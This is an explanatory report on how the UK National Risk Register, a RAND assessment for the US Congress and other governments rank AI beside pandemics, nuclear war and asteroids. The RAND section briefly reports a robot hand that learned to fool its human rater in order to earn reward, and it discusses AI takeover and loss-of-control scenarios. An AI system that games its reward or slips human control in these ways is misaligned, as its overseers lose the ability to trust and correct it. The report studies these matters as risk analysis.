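# How Governments Rank Artificial Intelligence in National Risk Registers and Catastrophic-Risk Assessments

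## How do governments compare one national risk with another?

A national risk register is a government's published list of serious risks to the country, usually with scores for how likely each one is and how much harm it would do. Most entries are pandemics, floods, terrorist attacks, power failures and industrial accidents. Officials use the scores to decide which risks to prepare for and how much. Artificial intelligence (AI) fits this scheme awkwardly. The United Kingdom, for example, treats AI as a long-term pressure and does not score it alongside those events. This choice is hard to understand without knowing the scoring rules.

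The UK is a good first case because its government publishes its scales as well as its results. The government keeps a classified National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) and releases a public version, the National Risk Register (NRR). The latest edition, *National Risk Register 2026* (UK government, 2026), came out on 14 July 2026 and has 95 entries. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK government, 2026) counts these as 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios.

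### What a register is for

The *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) is a tool for emergency planners, and the UK government warns readers not to treat its scenarios as predictions of what is most likely to happen. Officials aim for a representative range of risks rather than a complete list, because very different causes lead to the same few consequences: many people dead or injured, contaminated ground, no electricity, no water. A hospital needs a working generator whether a storm or a saboteur cut the power. Planners who prepare for these consequences have therefore made much of the preparation they need even for an event that nobody thought to list.

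Much of the planning happens locally. England has 38 local resilience forums, which are partnerships of emergency services, councils and health providers, and each draws up its own community risk register. Cumbria's forum is concerned about fuel deliveries to rural communities, and Lincolnshire's about surges from the North Sea.

The government also chooses what goes on the national list by how useful it is to planners. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next edition would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The Cabinet Office minister Dan Jarvis replied that the government keeps the entries under review so that they remain "the most appropriate scenarios to inform emergency preparedness and resilience activity" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). By that standard, even a serious danger can be a poor entry if there is no emergency response to plan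 for.

Several other official documents cover some of the same ground as a risk register. A national security strategy sets out a government's aims, alliances and spending plans. The UK government published its current strategy in June 2025, separately from the register. An intelligence threat assessment deals chiefly with adversaries' intentions and capabilities, so it contains little about heatwaves or burst reservoirs. British intelligence agencies contribute to the NSRA, but their judgements are one of many inputs. Foresight exercises describe several possible futures, often decades ahead, without estimating how likely each one is, whereas a register assigns a numerical likelihood to a specified event within a short, fixed period.

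Some specialist assessments are closer in form to the register. The UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026) covers the likelihood and impact of health threats over the next five years, and the agency presents it as a more detailed companion to the register.

### From a proposal to a point on the matrix

The process starts with a consultation in which government departments, the devolved governments, scientists, universities and industry suggest risks. Under the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, each risk then has an owner, a department or other public body that must assess how likely the risk is and how much damage it would do.

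The owner next has to define the risk specifically enough to score it, since "flooding" could mean anything from a wet cellar to a submerged city. With help from experts, the owner writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding highly unlikely variations. For river flooding, the 2026 edition uses a two-week flood in a large urban area, with electricity and telecommunications out for several weeks. The scores apply to that scenario, so a smaller flood is much more likely than the register's figure indicates, and a larger one is still possible.

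The owner then estimates the chance that the scenario will happen at least once within the assessment period. This is five years for accidents, natural hazards and other risks without malicious intent behind them. For malicious risks such as terrorism and cyber attacks it is two years, because, the UK government explains, such threats can change much more quickly. The percentage becomes a score from 1 to 5. Impact has a score from 1 to 5 as well, and the 2025 edition gives these examples of the bands:

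| Score | Likelihood within the assessment period | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% | 1–8 | millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | billions |
| 5 | over 25% | more than 1,000 | tens of billions |

(The rows do not link the scales to one another. A risk can score 1 for likelihood and 5 for impact, and some do.)

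The top likelihood band begins at only 25% because every entry on the list is a bad version of a rare event, and a scale divided evenly from 0 to 100% would put nearly all of them in the lowest band. Each likelihood band instead starts at about five times the level of the one below. The bands for deaths also widen roughly fivefold at each step, and those for cost widen tenfold.

The register assesses accidents over five years and attacks over two, so an accident and an attack in the same likelihood column can have different yearly chances. If a risk is equally likely to occur every year and its chance over T years is P, its chance in a single year is 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T). An accident with a 5–25% chance over five years therefore has about a 1–5.6% chance in any one year, while an attack with a 5–25% chance over two years has about a 2.5–13.4% chance. At either end of the range, the attack is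 more than twice as likely in a given year.

Risk owners estimate the likelihood of non-malicious risks, such as storms and rail accidents, from data, modelling and expert analysis. Storms and rail accidents have long records, but attackers choose when to act and respond to defences. Assessors therefore judge the likelihood of an attack from the attackers' intent, their capability and the target's vulnerability. A group might want to release a nerve agent, for example, but have nobody who can make one. The assessors combine the three judgements into one percentage, which lets them plot a terrorist attack on the same chart as a drought. The 2025 edition gives no formula for combining them, so outsiders cannot recalculate the result.

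For impact, the owner works through seven dimensions:

- human welfare, which includes deaths, injuries, illness and the need for evacuation or shelter
- essential services such as health care, energy, water, transport and food
- the economy
- the environment
- security, including the police, the armed forces and the courts
- changes in public behaviour, and public outrage
- international effects, from damaged relations to displaced people

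Officials score each of the seven dimensions from 0 to 5 and combine the scores into a single impact score. According to the 2026 guide, the most severe consequences have the most influence on this score, so a risk that kills few people can still rank high if it severely disrupts essential services. The scoring focuses on harm inside the UK, even when the event happens abroad.

The UK government calls its top impact score "catastrophic". The score covers anything above 1,000 deaths, with no upper limit. Researchers who write about global catastrophes usually mean events that kill a large share of humanity, and the UK scale has no separate band for those.

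Experts from government, industry, charities and universities then challenge the draft. They look for inconsistent scores, fill gaps in the evidence and identify uncertainties. The Cabinet Office reported that the full assessment finished in autumn 2022 drew on hundreds of experts and 25,000 pieces of data. Each score has a confidence rating based on the quality of the evidence, the assumptions in the analysis and outside events that could affect the score. On the page for an individual risk, lines extending from the plotted point show the uncertainty.

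The last step is to place each risk on a matrix, a grid with likelihood along one side and impact up the other. Each band for likelihood or deaths is about five times the one below it, so a step up in one roughly offsets a step down in the other. A risk that scores 4 for impact and 2 for likelihood therefore has about the same expected deaths as one that scores 3 for both, if they have the same assessment period and their impact scores rest on deaths alone. This equivalence fails in the top impact row, where an event that kills 1,100 people gets the same score as one that kills 500,000.

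To protect sensitive information, the government groups certain risks by theme and plots the average of their scores on the public matrix. For example, several scenarios for conventional attacks on infrastructure appear as a single point.

Until recently, officials put the whole assessment through this process in one large exercise. Since the 2025 edition, they have revised individual risks whenever new evidence or events call for it.

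### Acute and chronic risks

The matrix includes only acute risks, which are discrete events that may require an emergency response from government. Chronic risks are continuing challenges that erode the economy, national security or people's way of life, generally over many years. Ministers respond to acute risks with ambulances, soldiers and stockpiles, and to chronic risks mostly by changing policy.

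The official examples each pair a chronic risk with an acute one that it worsens. Climate change makes floods and wildfires more frequent and more severe. Antimicrobial resistance, the process by which bacteria and other microbes stop responding to medicines, could make a pandemic considerably deadlier, because patients weakened by the new disease would catch secondary bacterial infections that antibiotics no longer cured.

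These pairs suggest that a risk is acute if its harm arrives as an event that can be dated, whatever its subject matter. For example, the government lists animal disease as a chronic risk but puts an outbreak of foot and mouth disease on the matrix as an acute one.

Chronic risks last appeared in the register in 2020. The UK government now assesses them separately because it considers estimates of probability and impact less suited to problems that are spread across a whole system and do not end. Its analysts use futures and systems thinking instead, and the government published the results in July 2025 as the *Chronic Risks Analysis*. Each time officials update the NSRA and the register, however, risk owners must show how chronic risks, including AI, appear in acute events or make them worse.

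### A pandemic on the scales

Before 2023, the UK government based its pandemic scenario on an illness resembling influenza. After COVID-19 it broadened its planning, and it now gives priority to unknown pathogens, or "disease X", the World Health Organization's term for a future pandemic whose cause nobody has yet identified. In the 2026 pandemic entry's reasonable worst case, up to half the population falls ill with symptoms.

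A pandemic in this sense has no malicious actor behind it, so officials assess its likelihood over five years. They put the chance at 5–25%, which gives it a likelihood score of 4. If the risk is the same every year, the annual chance is between about 1% and 5.6%.

The overall impact score is 5, and part of it is easy to reconstruct. Casualties on the human welfare dimension include people who fall ill, and the top band begins at 2,000 casualties. If half of a population of about 69 million fell ill, there would be more than 34 million casualties, about 17,000 times that threshold. In the scenario, health and social care also face much heavier demand for several years, and businesses have to cope with long staff absences.

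The 2026 guide labels a likelihood of 4, meaning 5–25%, "High". British intelligence analysts call the same range "highly unlikely" on the yardstick they use to put probabilities into words. Both descriptions are correct because the scenario will probably not happen in the next five years but is still among the more likely entries in a register of rare disasters.

### Where the other great dangers sit

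The only other risk in the pandemic's square in 2026 is the failure of water infrastructure or loss of drinking water. *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), from the Business Continuity Institute (BCI), a professional body, describes these two as the most severe risks now facing the country. A year and a half earlier, water failure was in the lowest impact row. The UK government says the rating rose because further analysis pointed to much more serious effects on essential services than officials had expected. A cyber attack on water infrastructure, new in 2026, is rated far lower. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* gives its impact as moderate, with up to 200 deaths and costs in the hundreds of millions of pounds.

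The table sets the pandemic beside some other very destructive scenarios. Where a likelihood comes from the 2025 edition, the table marks it.

| Risk | Impact score, 2026 | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 5 | 5–25% |
| Water infrastructure failure | 5 | 5–25% |
| National power outage | 5 | 1–5% (2025 edition) |
| Large chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack | 5 | 1–5% (2025 edition) |
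| Civil nuclear accident | 5 | under 0.2% (2025 edition) |
| Nuclear miscalculation abroad | 4 | 1–5% |

A national power outage is rated 5 because water, sewage, fuel and communications would fail soon after the electricity did. Great Britain has never had a nationwide outage, according to a report on an earlier edition by The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, but other countries have had comparable failures. For the 2026 edition, officials drew on the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal, but they still describe the likelihood as low.

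The civil nuclear scenario is an accident at a British site that releases radioactive material beyond the site boundary. The Cabinet Office's *Civil nuclear accident* page, from the 2023 edition, cites the small number of accidents worldwide since commercial nuclear power began in 1956 and the safety procedures that British law requires. The matrix works best for dangers like this one, where the physics is well understood and there are decades of operating experience.

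The government divides chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks into three entries by size. In 2026, a medium-scale attack scores 4 for impact, with a likelihood of 1–5%, and a small-scale attack scores 2, with a likelihood of 5–25%. A large-scale attack now has the same impact and likelihood scores as a civil nuclear accident. Their likelihood scores differed in 2025, so officials must have revised at least one of them.

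Nuclear miscalculation may rank lower than readers expect. The Cabinet Office's *Nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK* defines it as one state misreading another's intentions, wrongly believing an attack is coming and launching a nuclear strike. The 2026 edition limits the scenario to countries other than the UK and its allies. The scenario has an impact score of 4, one below a failure of the water supply, and is in the same square of the risk matrix as heatwaves and river flooding. The rule about domestic harm probably explains much of why the score isn't higher, since most of the dead would be in other countries. Officials also gave the risk a lower likelihood than in the 2025 edition.

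A nuclear attack on the UK itself has no public score. The Cabinet Office's *Conventional attack on the UK mainland or overseas territories* page, also from the 2023 edition, mentions a separate scenario for a nuclear attack. The government keeps the position on the matrix classified even for an attack with conventional missiles.

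## Where has the United Kingdom placed AI since 2023?

The UK government has classed AI as a chronic risk in every edition of its risk register since 2023 and has never plotted it on the risk matrix. Official attention to AI has grown, though. It received a brief mention in 2023 and a four-page entry in a separate publication in 2025. By 2026, officials had to consider it whenever they updated their assessments of other risks.

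### The 2020 edition

HM Government's *National Risk Register* (2020) is the last edition to show chronic risks on its matrix. None of the matrix's 38 categories concerns AI, and none of the risk summaries has a heading for it. The closest subjects are cyber attacks and disinformation, and the government had only just added the summary on disinformation.

In the 2020 edition, the government scored antimicrobial resistance and three categories of serious and organised crime for likelihood and impact, on the same grid as floods and terrorist attacks. It described climate change in a short section on long-term trends, without estimating how likely or harmful those trends were. The government later chose to stop scoring the problems it now calls chronic, though it had scored at least some of them in 2020.

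A short time horizon also worked against emerging technologies. Officials included only risks that could plausibly occur within two years, and they scored each by its likelihood in the next year. Even if an assessor in 2019 had expected AI to become dangerous by the late 2020s, the rules would have excluded it.

### August 2023: a chronic risk, outside the register

The next edition, the UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2023), came out on 3 August 2023. In its foreword Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, named AI as a technology that was transforming the world and bringing "opportunities, but also a number of risks". The edition covers 89 risks in nine themes but has no entry on AI, although it is detailed enough to list African horse sickness and African swine fever separately.

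*UK government risk register sets out 89 serious threats to national security* (Global Government Forum, 2023) reported that the register highlighted AI systems among the chronic risks, along with climate change, antimicrobial resistance, and serious and organised crime. The government left chronic risks off the register's matrix because, it said, emergency planners would find the register more usable if it contained only events they might have to respond to. It promised a separate process for identifying and assessing chronic risks.

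*Climate change dropped from government risk register* (Owen, 2023) included AI among the risks that the government had "dropped". That is accurate for antimicrobial resistance and organised crime, which lost their scores, but AI did not have a score before. Its position barely changed in 2023, except that the government now officially recognised it as a serious long-term risk.

The stated policy on chronic risks is enough to explain the missing AI entry. Secrecy is an unlikely explanation, though an AI scenario could have been withheld. The 2023 edition was the first to follow the structure and content of the classified National Security Risk Assessment, and the UK Government withheld highly sensitive information in only a small number of cases.

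The decision made the promised second process much more important. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, called the 2023 edition a step in the right direction. It also argued that, because the register no longer included chronic risks, the government needed to assess them promptly and thoroughly, include extreme risks and look 15 to 25 years ahead.

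### January 2025: a named driver

The next edition, in January 2025, kept AI off the matrix but labelled it more specifically, listing "impacts from use and capability of AI" among the drivers of chronic risk. A risk driver is a trend that makes other risks more likely or more harmful, not an event that officials score. In a written answer to an MP, published by Parallel Parliament, the government described the same edition as referring to AI "as a chronic risk". Officials therefore called AI both a risk driver and a chronic risk, and whether either term fits is disputed. Under both terms, AI had no likelihood or impact score.

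### The Chronic Risks Analysis of July 2025

The second process produced its first public result, the UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, almost two years after the government had promised it. The document lists 26 risks under seven themes but includes assessments of only 25, because officials were still reviewing the effects of end-to-end encryption, which prevents anyone except the sender and the recipient from reading a message. AI is in the technology and cyber security theme, along with encryption, cyber threats, reliance on digital platforms and the dominance of a few global technology companies.

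The Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science developed the method together. For each risk, they gathered published evidence and asked officials and academics to challenge it. They then described possible futures, using existing government scenarios where available and holding workshops otherwise. Finally, they mapped which chronic and acute risks were most likely to affect one another.

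The government also published instructions for organisations that want to run a similar exercise. Participants choose several chronic risks, at random if they like, and write short scenarios in which the risks combine. They pick one scenario and trace its consequences 2–3 years ahead, then 3–5 years, then 5–20. They then propose responses and choose three priorities.

In the government's own worked example, advances in ransomware designed with AI make cyber attacks more frequent and more severe. (Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays.) Companies try to hire more security staff, but there are too few skilled workers, so many companies remain exposed. A business could learn from this exercise that it should train its own staff, but not how likely the scenario is or whether to spend its next pound on ransomware defences or flood barriers.

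### What the AI entry covers

The AI entry focuses on frontier AI, which the government defines as highly capable models that can perform a wide range of tasks. Most of the entry covers harms that were already familiar in 2025.

Some of these risks come from ordinary use. Models trained on biased data can produce unfair decisions, and the government suggests that a lack of diversity among developers could make this worse. The entry also covers privacy, copyright and rising energy consumption. Another concern is data poisoning, in which an attacker slips harmful material into a model's training data to distort its output.

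The government identifies repetitive jobs in finance and insurance as especially easy to automate. Income tax revenue could fall if fewer people have jobs. The entry also allows for a milder outcome in which businesses mostly use AI to assist their staff. One of the entry's two long-term uncertainties is how many jobs AI will displace and how many it will create.

A third group of harms comes from deliberate misuse. Criminals can use AI to commit fraud and produce child sexual abuse material, and propagandists can use it to make convincing disinformation. AI can also help people with little skill carry out cyber attacks. The government expects easier access to AI, particularly open-source models, to increase this danger in the short term. It also warns that AI-enabled disinformation could reduce trust in government, the media and technology companies, especially among people affected by job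 losses.

The other long-term uncertainty is an arms race. Countries that want economic and military advantages from AI may find it harder to agree on how to manage its misuse.

The entry gives biological weapons less space than fraud or job losses, mentioning them only in a diagram at the end that links AI to other risks. A label in the diagram, "Frontier AI may be used to design bioweapons", connects AI to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. A large-scale attack of this kind has the highest impact score in the register, but the entry does not discuss who might use AI in this way, how much it would help them or what would stop them.

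The official responses listed in the entry are mostly research and testing. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models and advises the government on the risks. The government also cites the NHS AI Lab, which brings together health providers, universities and technology companies. Another example is the Laboratory for AI Security Research, which the government announced in 2024 to strengthen Britain's cyber defences. The government presents these as examples, and they may not represent current policy.

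### What it leaves out

The entry's largest omission is loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human oversight and people cannot readily regain control. The nearest reference is a phrase in the entry's definition about rapid advances "outpacing safety measures". However, according to the written answer published by Parallel Parliament, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has its own AI risk register, which includes loss-of-control scenarios.

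The entry also does not mention AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) or accidents in essential services that depend on AI. It almost always describes AI as either a flawed product or a tool that someone uses. It contains no estimate of deaths or total economic cost, so readers cannot compare AI with the risks on the matrix or with the other chronic risks.

Some of the entry's evidence was already old when the government published it. Eight of its 14 footnotes cite material from 2023 or earlier. One of these, a 2023 government review, is the source for the statement that the computing power used to train AI models is "currently" doubling every three to four months. The entry's examples of what AI can do include generating content, passing exams and making images from text. These abilities were impressive in 2023, but they are a poor guide to what the systems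 in use by the end of 2026 can do.

This will probably remain a problem. The UK Government calls the analysis a snapshot and plans to publish a new one before the end of the current Parliament, which can last until 2029. Four years is a very long interval for AI, though reasonable for a subject such as demographic change. The matrix does not make up for this gap because it does not include AI.

### The 2026 edition

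Ministers talked prominently about AI when the government published the 2026 register in July. The Cabinet Office's press release for the launch, *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026), opened with how fast the climate is changing and AI is evolving. Darren Jones, the Chief Secretary to the Prime Minister, told Parliament that both demanded attention. Both are chronic risks in the register's terms.

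The official guide to the 2026 edition discusses AI in two places. In the definition of chronic risks, the UK government gives "the evolving impact of artificial intelligence" as an example. In a paragraph on technology, it explains that AI can automate cyber attacks, speed them up and let less skilled people carry them out. AI is not in the guide's list of the most significant risks, or among the six risks it describes at greater length.

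Nor is AI itself among the new entries, although several of them concern digital systems. The press release gives the number of new risks as seven, but it names only some of them. The guide names seven, and the two lists do not quite match:

| New risk | Named in the guide | Named in the press release |
|---|---|---|
| Interference in the democratic process | yes | yes |
| Cyber attack on water infrastructure | yes | yes |
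| Cyber attack on data infrastructure | yes | yes |
| Disruption to data infrastructure | yes | no |
| Digital resilience failure | yes | yes |
| Disruption to the criminal justice system | yes | no |
| Accidental damage to the national gas transmission network | yes | no |
| Cyber attack on police systems | no | yes |

Together the lists contain eight additions, but there were probably only seven. The 2023 edition had 89 entries. The only removal the Cabinet Office announced in 2026 was the disruption of Russian gas supplies, which it dropped because the UK had become less dependent on Russian gas. If the 2025 edition still had 89 entries, seven additions and one removal would give the 2026 total of 95. The attack on police systems is most likely part of the criminal justice entry, or another name for it.

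Two of the new digital risks, digital resilience failure and national disruption to data infrastructure, score 4 for both impact and likelihood, the same as severe space weather and outbreaks of emerging infectious diseases. On the public matrix, only a pandemic, failure of the water supply, and terrorist attacks in public places score higher on one scale and at least as high on the other. Cyber attacks score 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood.

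The government based the digital resilience entry on the July 2024 outage, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. AI did not cause that outage, and the entry measures how much the country depends on computer systems, whatever makes them fail, so its high score is not an indirect score for AI. The new cyber entries are more closely connected to AI, since the Cabinet Office linked them to rapid growth in its sophistication and spread. But in those entries, officials still score an attack on water or data systems by a person or a state.

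AI can still affect the scores, because risk owners must take chronic risks into account at each update. For example, the department that owns the risk of a cyber attack on the water supply has to consider whether AI has enabled more people to carry one out. If it has, the likelihood score should rise. The public would see the higher score but could not tell how much of the increase came from AI, because the guide does not break the scores down by cause.

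This arrangement works best when AI worsens a danger already on the list. It is less useful for an event that AI itself might cause, because that event needs an entry and a risk owner before anyone can adjust its score. The new risks named in July do not include the loss-of-control scenarios that an MP asked about in February.

The government has since begun planning, outside the register, for incidents of this kind. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament on 12 October 2026, the AI minister announced work on how the government should respond when AI agents cause serious harm, but he did not mention the register (Narayan, 2026).

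## What did the United States find when Congress ordered a comparison of catastrophic risks?

In the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which became law on 23 December 2022, Congress ordered a direct comparison of AI with nuclear war, pandemics and asteroid strikes. The UK register contains no such comparison. The researchers who made the US comparison expected the risk from AI to grow over the next decade, but found too little evidence to say how likely a catastrophe was.

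### What Congress asked for

Senators Rob Portman and Gary Peters introduced the first version, the U.S. Senate's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), that June. Their bill would have given the job to a new committee of several agencies. The final Act instead gave it to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which leads federal disaster relief. It required both to work with officials from across the government, including the defence and energy departments and NASA.

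Federal law defines a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events "consequential enough to significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". An existential risk is the potential for an outcome that would cause human extinction. Congress set no death threshold for either term. It also set a lower bar for a "threat" under the Act, which includes a danger that could cause the systemic failure of critical infrastructure, so a long national blackout might qualify. The Act's examples include pandemics, nuclear war and "emerging technologies", but not AI by name.

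The Secretary had a year to report to Congress and must report again every ten years. Under the Act, the report must include expert estimates of total global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, with likelihood and consequences given separately. Congress wanted estimates for individual threats only where they were "reasonably feasible and credible". It also asked for a forecast, in words and numbers, of whether the risk was likely to change significantly over the next ten years.

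### How RAND compared six hazards

The Department of Homeland Security and FEMA gave the research to a federally funded centre that RAND, an American research organisation, runs for the department. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) reviewed unclassified studies of six hazards. They took "emerging technologies" to mean AI and synthetic biology, and covered synthetic biology under pandemics. RAND's newsletter *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024) announced the results on 31 October, about ten months after the deadline for the Secretary's report. The findings do not necessarily represent the department's official opinion.

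For each hazard, the researchers considered deaths, damage to ecosystems, damage to economies and governments, and loss of human capabilities such as health and control over one's surroundings. Their lowest band for deaths is "millions or fewer". The top band on the UK scale begins at just over 1,000 deaths, so an accident that killed 5,000 people would be in the UK's highest band and the researchers' lowest.

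The assessment also included harm that builds up slowly. One example was AI spreading through critical infrastructure until, after a long process, civilisation collapsed. The UK government would call that a chronic risk.

The table summarises their findings.

| Hazard | Likelihood | Most serious consequences | Evidence | Risk over the next decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Deeply uncertain | Worsens other catastrophes; could destabilise society and disempower people | Little data and little rigorous modelling | Increasing, by an unknown amount |
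| Asteroid or comet impact | About once in 100 years (30 m wide), 100,000 years (300 m) or 10 million years (3 km) | From the destruction of a city to possible human extinction | Geological record and astronomical observations | Constant or decreasing |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century range from negligible to over 80% | Hundreds of millions of direct deaths, billions of indirect ones | Good on direct effects, weaker on indirect ones | Increasing |
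| Severe climate change | Warming of 2°C likely; over 4°C less than 1% | Deaths, damaged ecosystems, slower economic growth | Good on near-term temperatures, weaker on later decades and tipping points | Increasing |
| Severe pandemic | No single figure; human behaviour raises it | Mass illness and death, social and economic disruption | Strong on natural outbreaks, weak on laboratory accidents and engineered diseases | Increasing |
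| Supervolcano | About once in 15,000 years | Damaged ecosystems, then deaths and social instability | Clear that eruptions happen; limited on timing and global effects | Constant |

Willis and colleagues did not rank the six hazards or combine them into the 30-year figure that Congress had requested. They chose not to rely on probabilities partly because evidence was sparse for several hazards, and they expected that even a structured survey of experts would produce figures they had little confidence in. They also thought the hazards arose from such different processes that a single column of percentages would hide more than it revealed.

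The warning about false precision is fair, but Congress had explicitly asked for expert estimates. The researchers could have reported a wide range for AI and labelled it weak evidence, much as they did for nuclear war. Without a range, an official dividing a budget among the six hazards cannot tell whether to spend more on AI than on asteroids.

### Why asteroids have a number and AI does not

Astronomers can calculate a large asteroid's orbit and work out whether it will hit the Earth. Craters and other geological traces show how often impacts have happened, and physicists can estimate the immediate damage from an object of a given size. Human decisions don't affect how often asteroids arrive, so the historical rate is a good guide to the future.

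If an event has a yearly chance p, the chance that it happens at least once in 30 years is 1 − (1 − p)^30. This gives about 0.2% for a supervolcanic eruption and about 0.0003%, or 1 in 330,000, for the impact of an asteroid 3 km wide. The chance is about 26% for an object 30 m wide, though it would probably hit ocean or thinly populated land, which cover most of the Earth's surface.

The risk of nuclear war is harder to estimate. The researchers quoted the mathematician Martin Hellman, who puts the chance of a large-scale nuclear war at around 1% a year, or about 54% by 2100. They also quoted a group of forecasters with strong track records, who gave a 4% chance of nuclear catastrophe by the same date. The two figures describe somewhat different outcomes, but they still show how little agreement there is about the likelihood, even though researchers know what a nuclear weapon does to a city.

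Analysts have no reliable estimate of how likely an AI catastrophe is and do not understand its consequences well, because there has been none to study and nobody has a rigorous model of one. Willis and colleagues called the risk "deeply uncertain", a technical term for cases where analysts do not know, or cannot agree on, how the important causes interact, what probabilities to use or how to value the outcomes. The risk also depends heavily on how carefully people build and use AI.

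The researchers also expected AI to do most of its harm by worsening other dangers, which makes its risk harder to estimate. For example, calculating how much AI adds to the yearly risk of nuclear war requires knowing both the chance of war without AI and how much AI multiplies that chance, and there is no credible estimate of either.

In a 2022 survey of 559 machine-learning researchers, the median answer was a 5% chance that advanced AI would have an "extremely bad" long-run effect, such as human extinction. Willis and colleagues cited this as evidence of what people in the field believe, not as their own estimate.

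### What the researchers concluded about AI

The assessment compares AI to petrol on a fire. Unlike an asteroid, AI has no physical force of its own, so the researchers looked for ways it could make existing dangers more likely or more severe. They divided these into deliberate misuse and systems that behave in ways their users did not intend.

In a 2017 experiment, researchers trained a robot hand to grab a ball by rewarding it when a human observer thought it had succeeded. The system instead learned to hover the hand between the ball and the camera, an unintended behaviour that looked like a grab and earned the reward. Similarly, a farming system that aims only for the largest harvest might speed up deforestation because its goal doesn't include protecting forests.

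For nuclear war, the researchers thought a machine launching weapons by itself was the least likely route. They were more worried that a leader would believe a faulty system's false warning of an attack. A government might also start a war because it trusted AI to find and destroy all of an enemy's missiles. For pandemics, they warned that AI could help someone design a dangerous pathogen, but that person would still need the equipment and skill to make it.

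Overall, the assessment found inadequate evidence that these effects would lead to global catastrophe within the period it covered. It was most dismissive of scenarios in which AI takes control from humans. It called the likelihood over a century unknowable, but found "no compelling evidence" that such a takeover could happen in the next 30 years. It also examined what a highly capable system would have to do to cause a catastrophe, and found the existing answers speculative.

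That question is a good one, but the 30-year judgement has weak support. A lack of evidence that something will happen is not evidence that it won't, particularly when the same researchers consider the subject deeply uncertain. The two works they cited concern AI consciousness and whether language models gain new abilities suddenly as they grow, and neither is a forecast of what AI will be able to do by the 2050s. The assessment also describes existing AI systems as "narrow", meaning each is limited to a single kind of mental task. That description was already debatable for the chatbots of 2024, and it does not fit the general-purpose systems in use in late 2026.

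The researchers were not entirely consistent about the trend. They listed AI risk as increasing in their table of ten-year changes, but wrote elsewhere that uncertainties made the change difficult to determine with confidence. They probably expected the risk to rise but could not say how far or how fast.

The researchers suggested ways to prevent harm from AI, such as testing systems, keeping humans in charge of high-risk decisions and retaining the ability to reverse a deployment. But they marked response and recovery "not applicable" for AI because they could not predict what a catastrophe would look like. For nuclear war, they listed stockpiles of food and medicine, which could also help after an AI disaster. The UK government's decision in October 2026 to plan for serious harm from AI agents also suggests that officials can prepare without knowing exactly how the harm will happen.

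### Global hazards and domestic scenarios

RAND's researchers counted deaths worldwide, while the UK register focuses on domestic harm. The difference is clearest for nuclear war, which was among the gravest dangers RAND considered, whereas a nuclear strike abroad scores below the maximum for impact in the UK register. FEMA's National Threat and Hazard Identification and Risk Assessment is closer to the UK register because it deals with harm to the United States.

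British officials score a single scenario, whereas RAND's researchers started with a whole hazard and traced several ways it might unfold. For asteroids, these ranged from the destruction of a city to a threat to the human species. RAND's method can include a danger with no defined event and no usable probability, so AI could appear beside the other hazards. But it gives a hospital or local council much less to plan with than a scenario that specifies how long the power will be out.

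Neither country gave AI a score. The UK classifies AI as a chronic risk, which rules out a score, while RAND's researchers included AI in the American comparison but judged the evidence too weak for an estimate. Better evidence could therefore give AI a score in the American assessment, but would not by itself put it on the British matrix.

### After the assessment

The Act also required a strategy for looking after the US population in a catastrophe. The U.S. Code requires the Secretary to add it as an annex to each of the federal government's joint operational plans. The strategy must cover basic needs, supplies of essential goods and help from allies. It must be based on the assumption that critical infrastructure has failed at several levels, that state and local governments are largely unable to function, and that the armed forces can offer little help.

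Congress set no deadline for the annex. FEMA must hold an exercise to test the strategy within a year of the annex being in place, and the Secretary must report to Congress within a year of the exercise, so any delay to the annex pushes back both deadlines. The requirement to write the annex was still in force in September 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Enhanced Catastrophic Incident Annex*, an unofficial copy of the law, but it is unclear whether officials have written it. The Act does not require another risk assessment until December 2033, which is a long wait given how quickly AI changes.

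FEMA's own survival, meanwhile, has been in doubt. The Congressional Research Service's *The FEMA Act of 2025* (2026) records that President Trump called for the agency's dissolution in its current form on the fourth day of his second term. By September 2026, FEMA was rebuilding after a year of upheaval, according to *FEMA's future looks clearer. Disaster aid is still uncertain* (Brown, 2026).

The Trump administration has also taken a different approach to preparedness. The White House's *Executive Order 14239* (2025), which Trump signed on 18 March, says that state and local governments and individuals should play a larger part. The Act encourages local readiness too, but its strategy has to work when state and local governments cannot. Trump also told officials to move away from "all-hazards" planning, which prepares for the common effects of many disasters. Willis and colleagues had favoured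 all-hazards strategies because they offer some protection against dangers that nobody can predict well.

The same order called for a United States National Risk Register within 240 days, by mid-November 2025. It was to quantify "natural and malign risks" to national infrastructure and guide federal budgets, private investment and the work of the intelligence agencies. It is unclear whether officials have completed it. Trump did not mention AI or the 2022 Act in the order. An attack using AI would count as a malign risk, but an AI system that accidentally shut down a power grid would be neither natural nor malign.

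## How do other countries and the European Union rank AI?

Switzerland and the Netherlands publish risk assessments about as detailed as the British one, and neither lists an event caused by AI among its leading risks. Swiss officials describe AI as part of a trend that may change other dangers. The Dutch security services have studied AI at length, but separately from the national ranking. In 2025 the European Union still had no integrated assessment of risks and threats in which it could include AI.

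### Two rankings beside the British one

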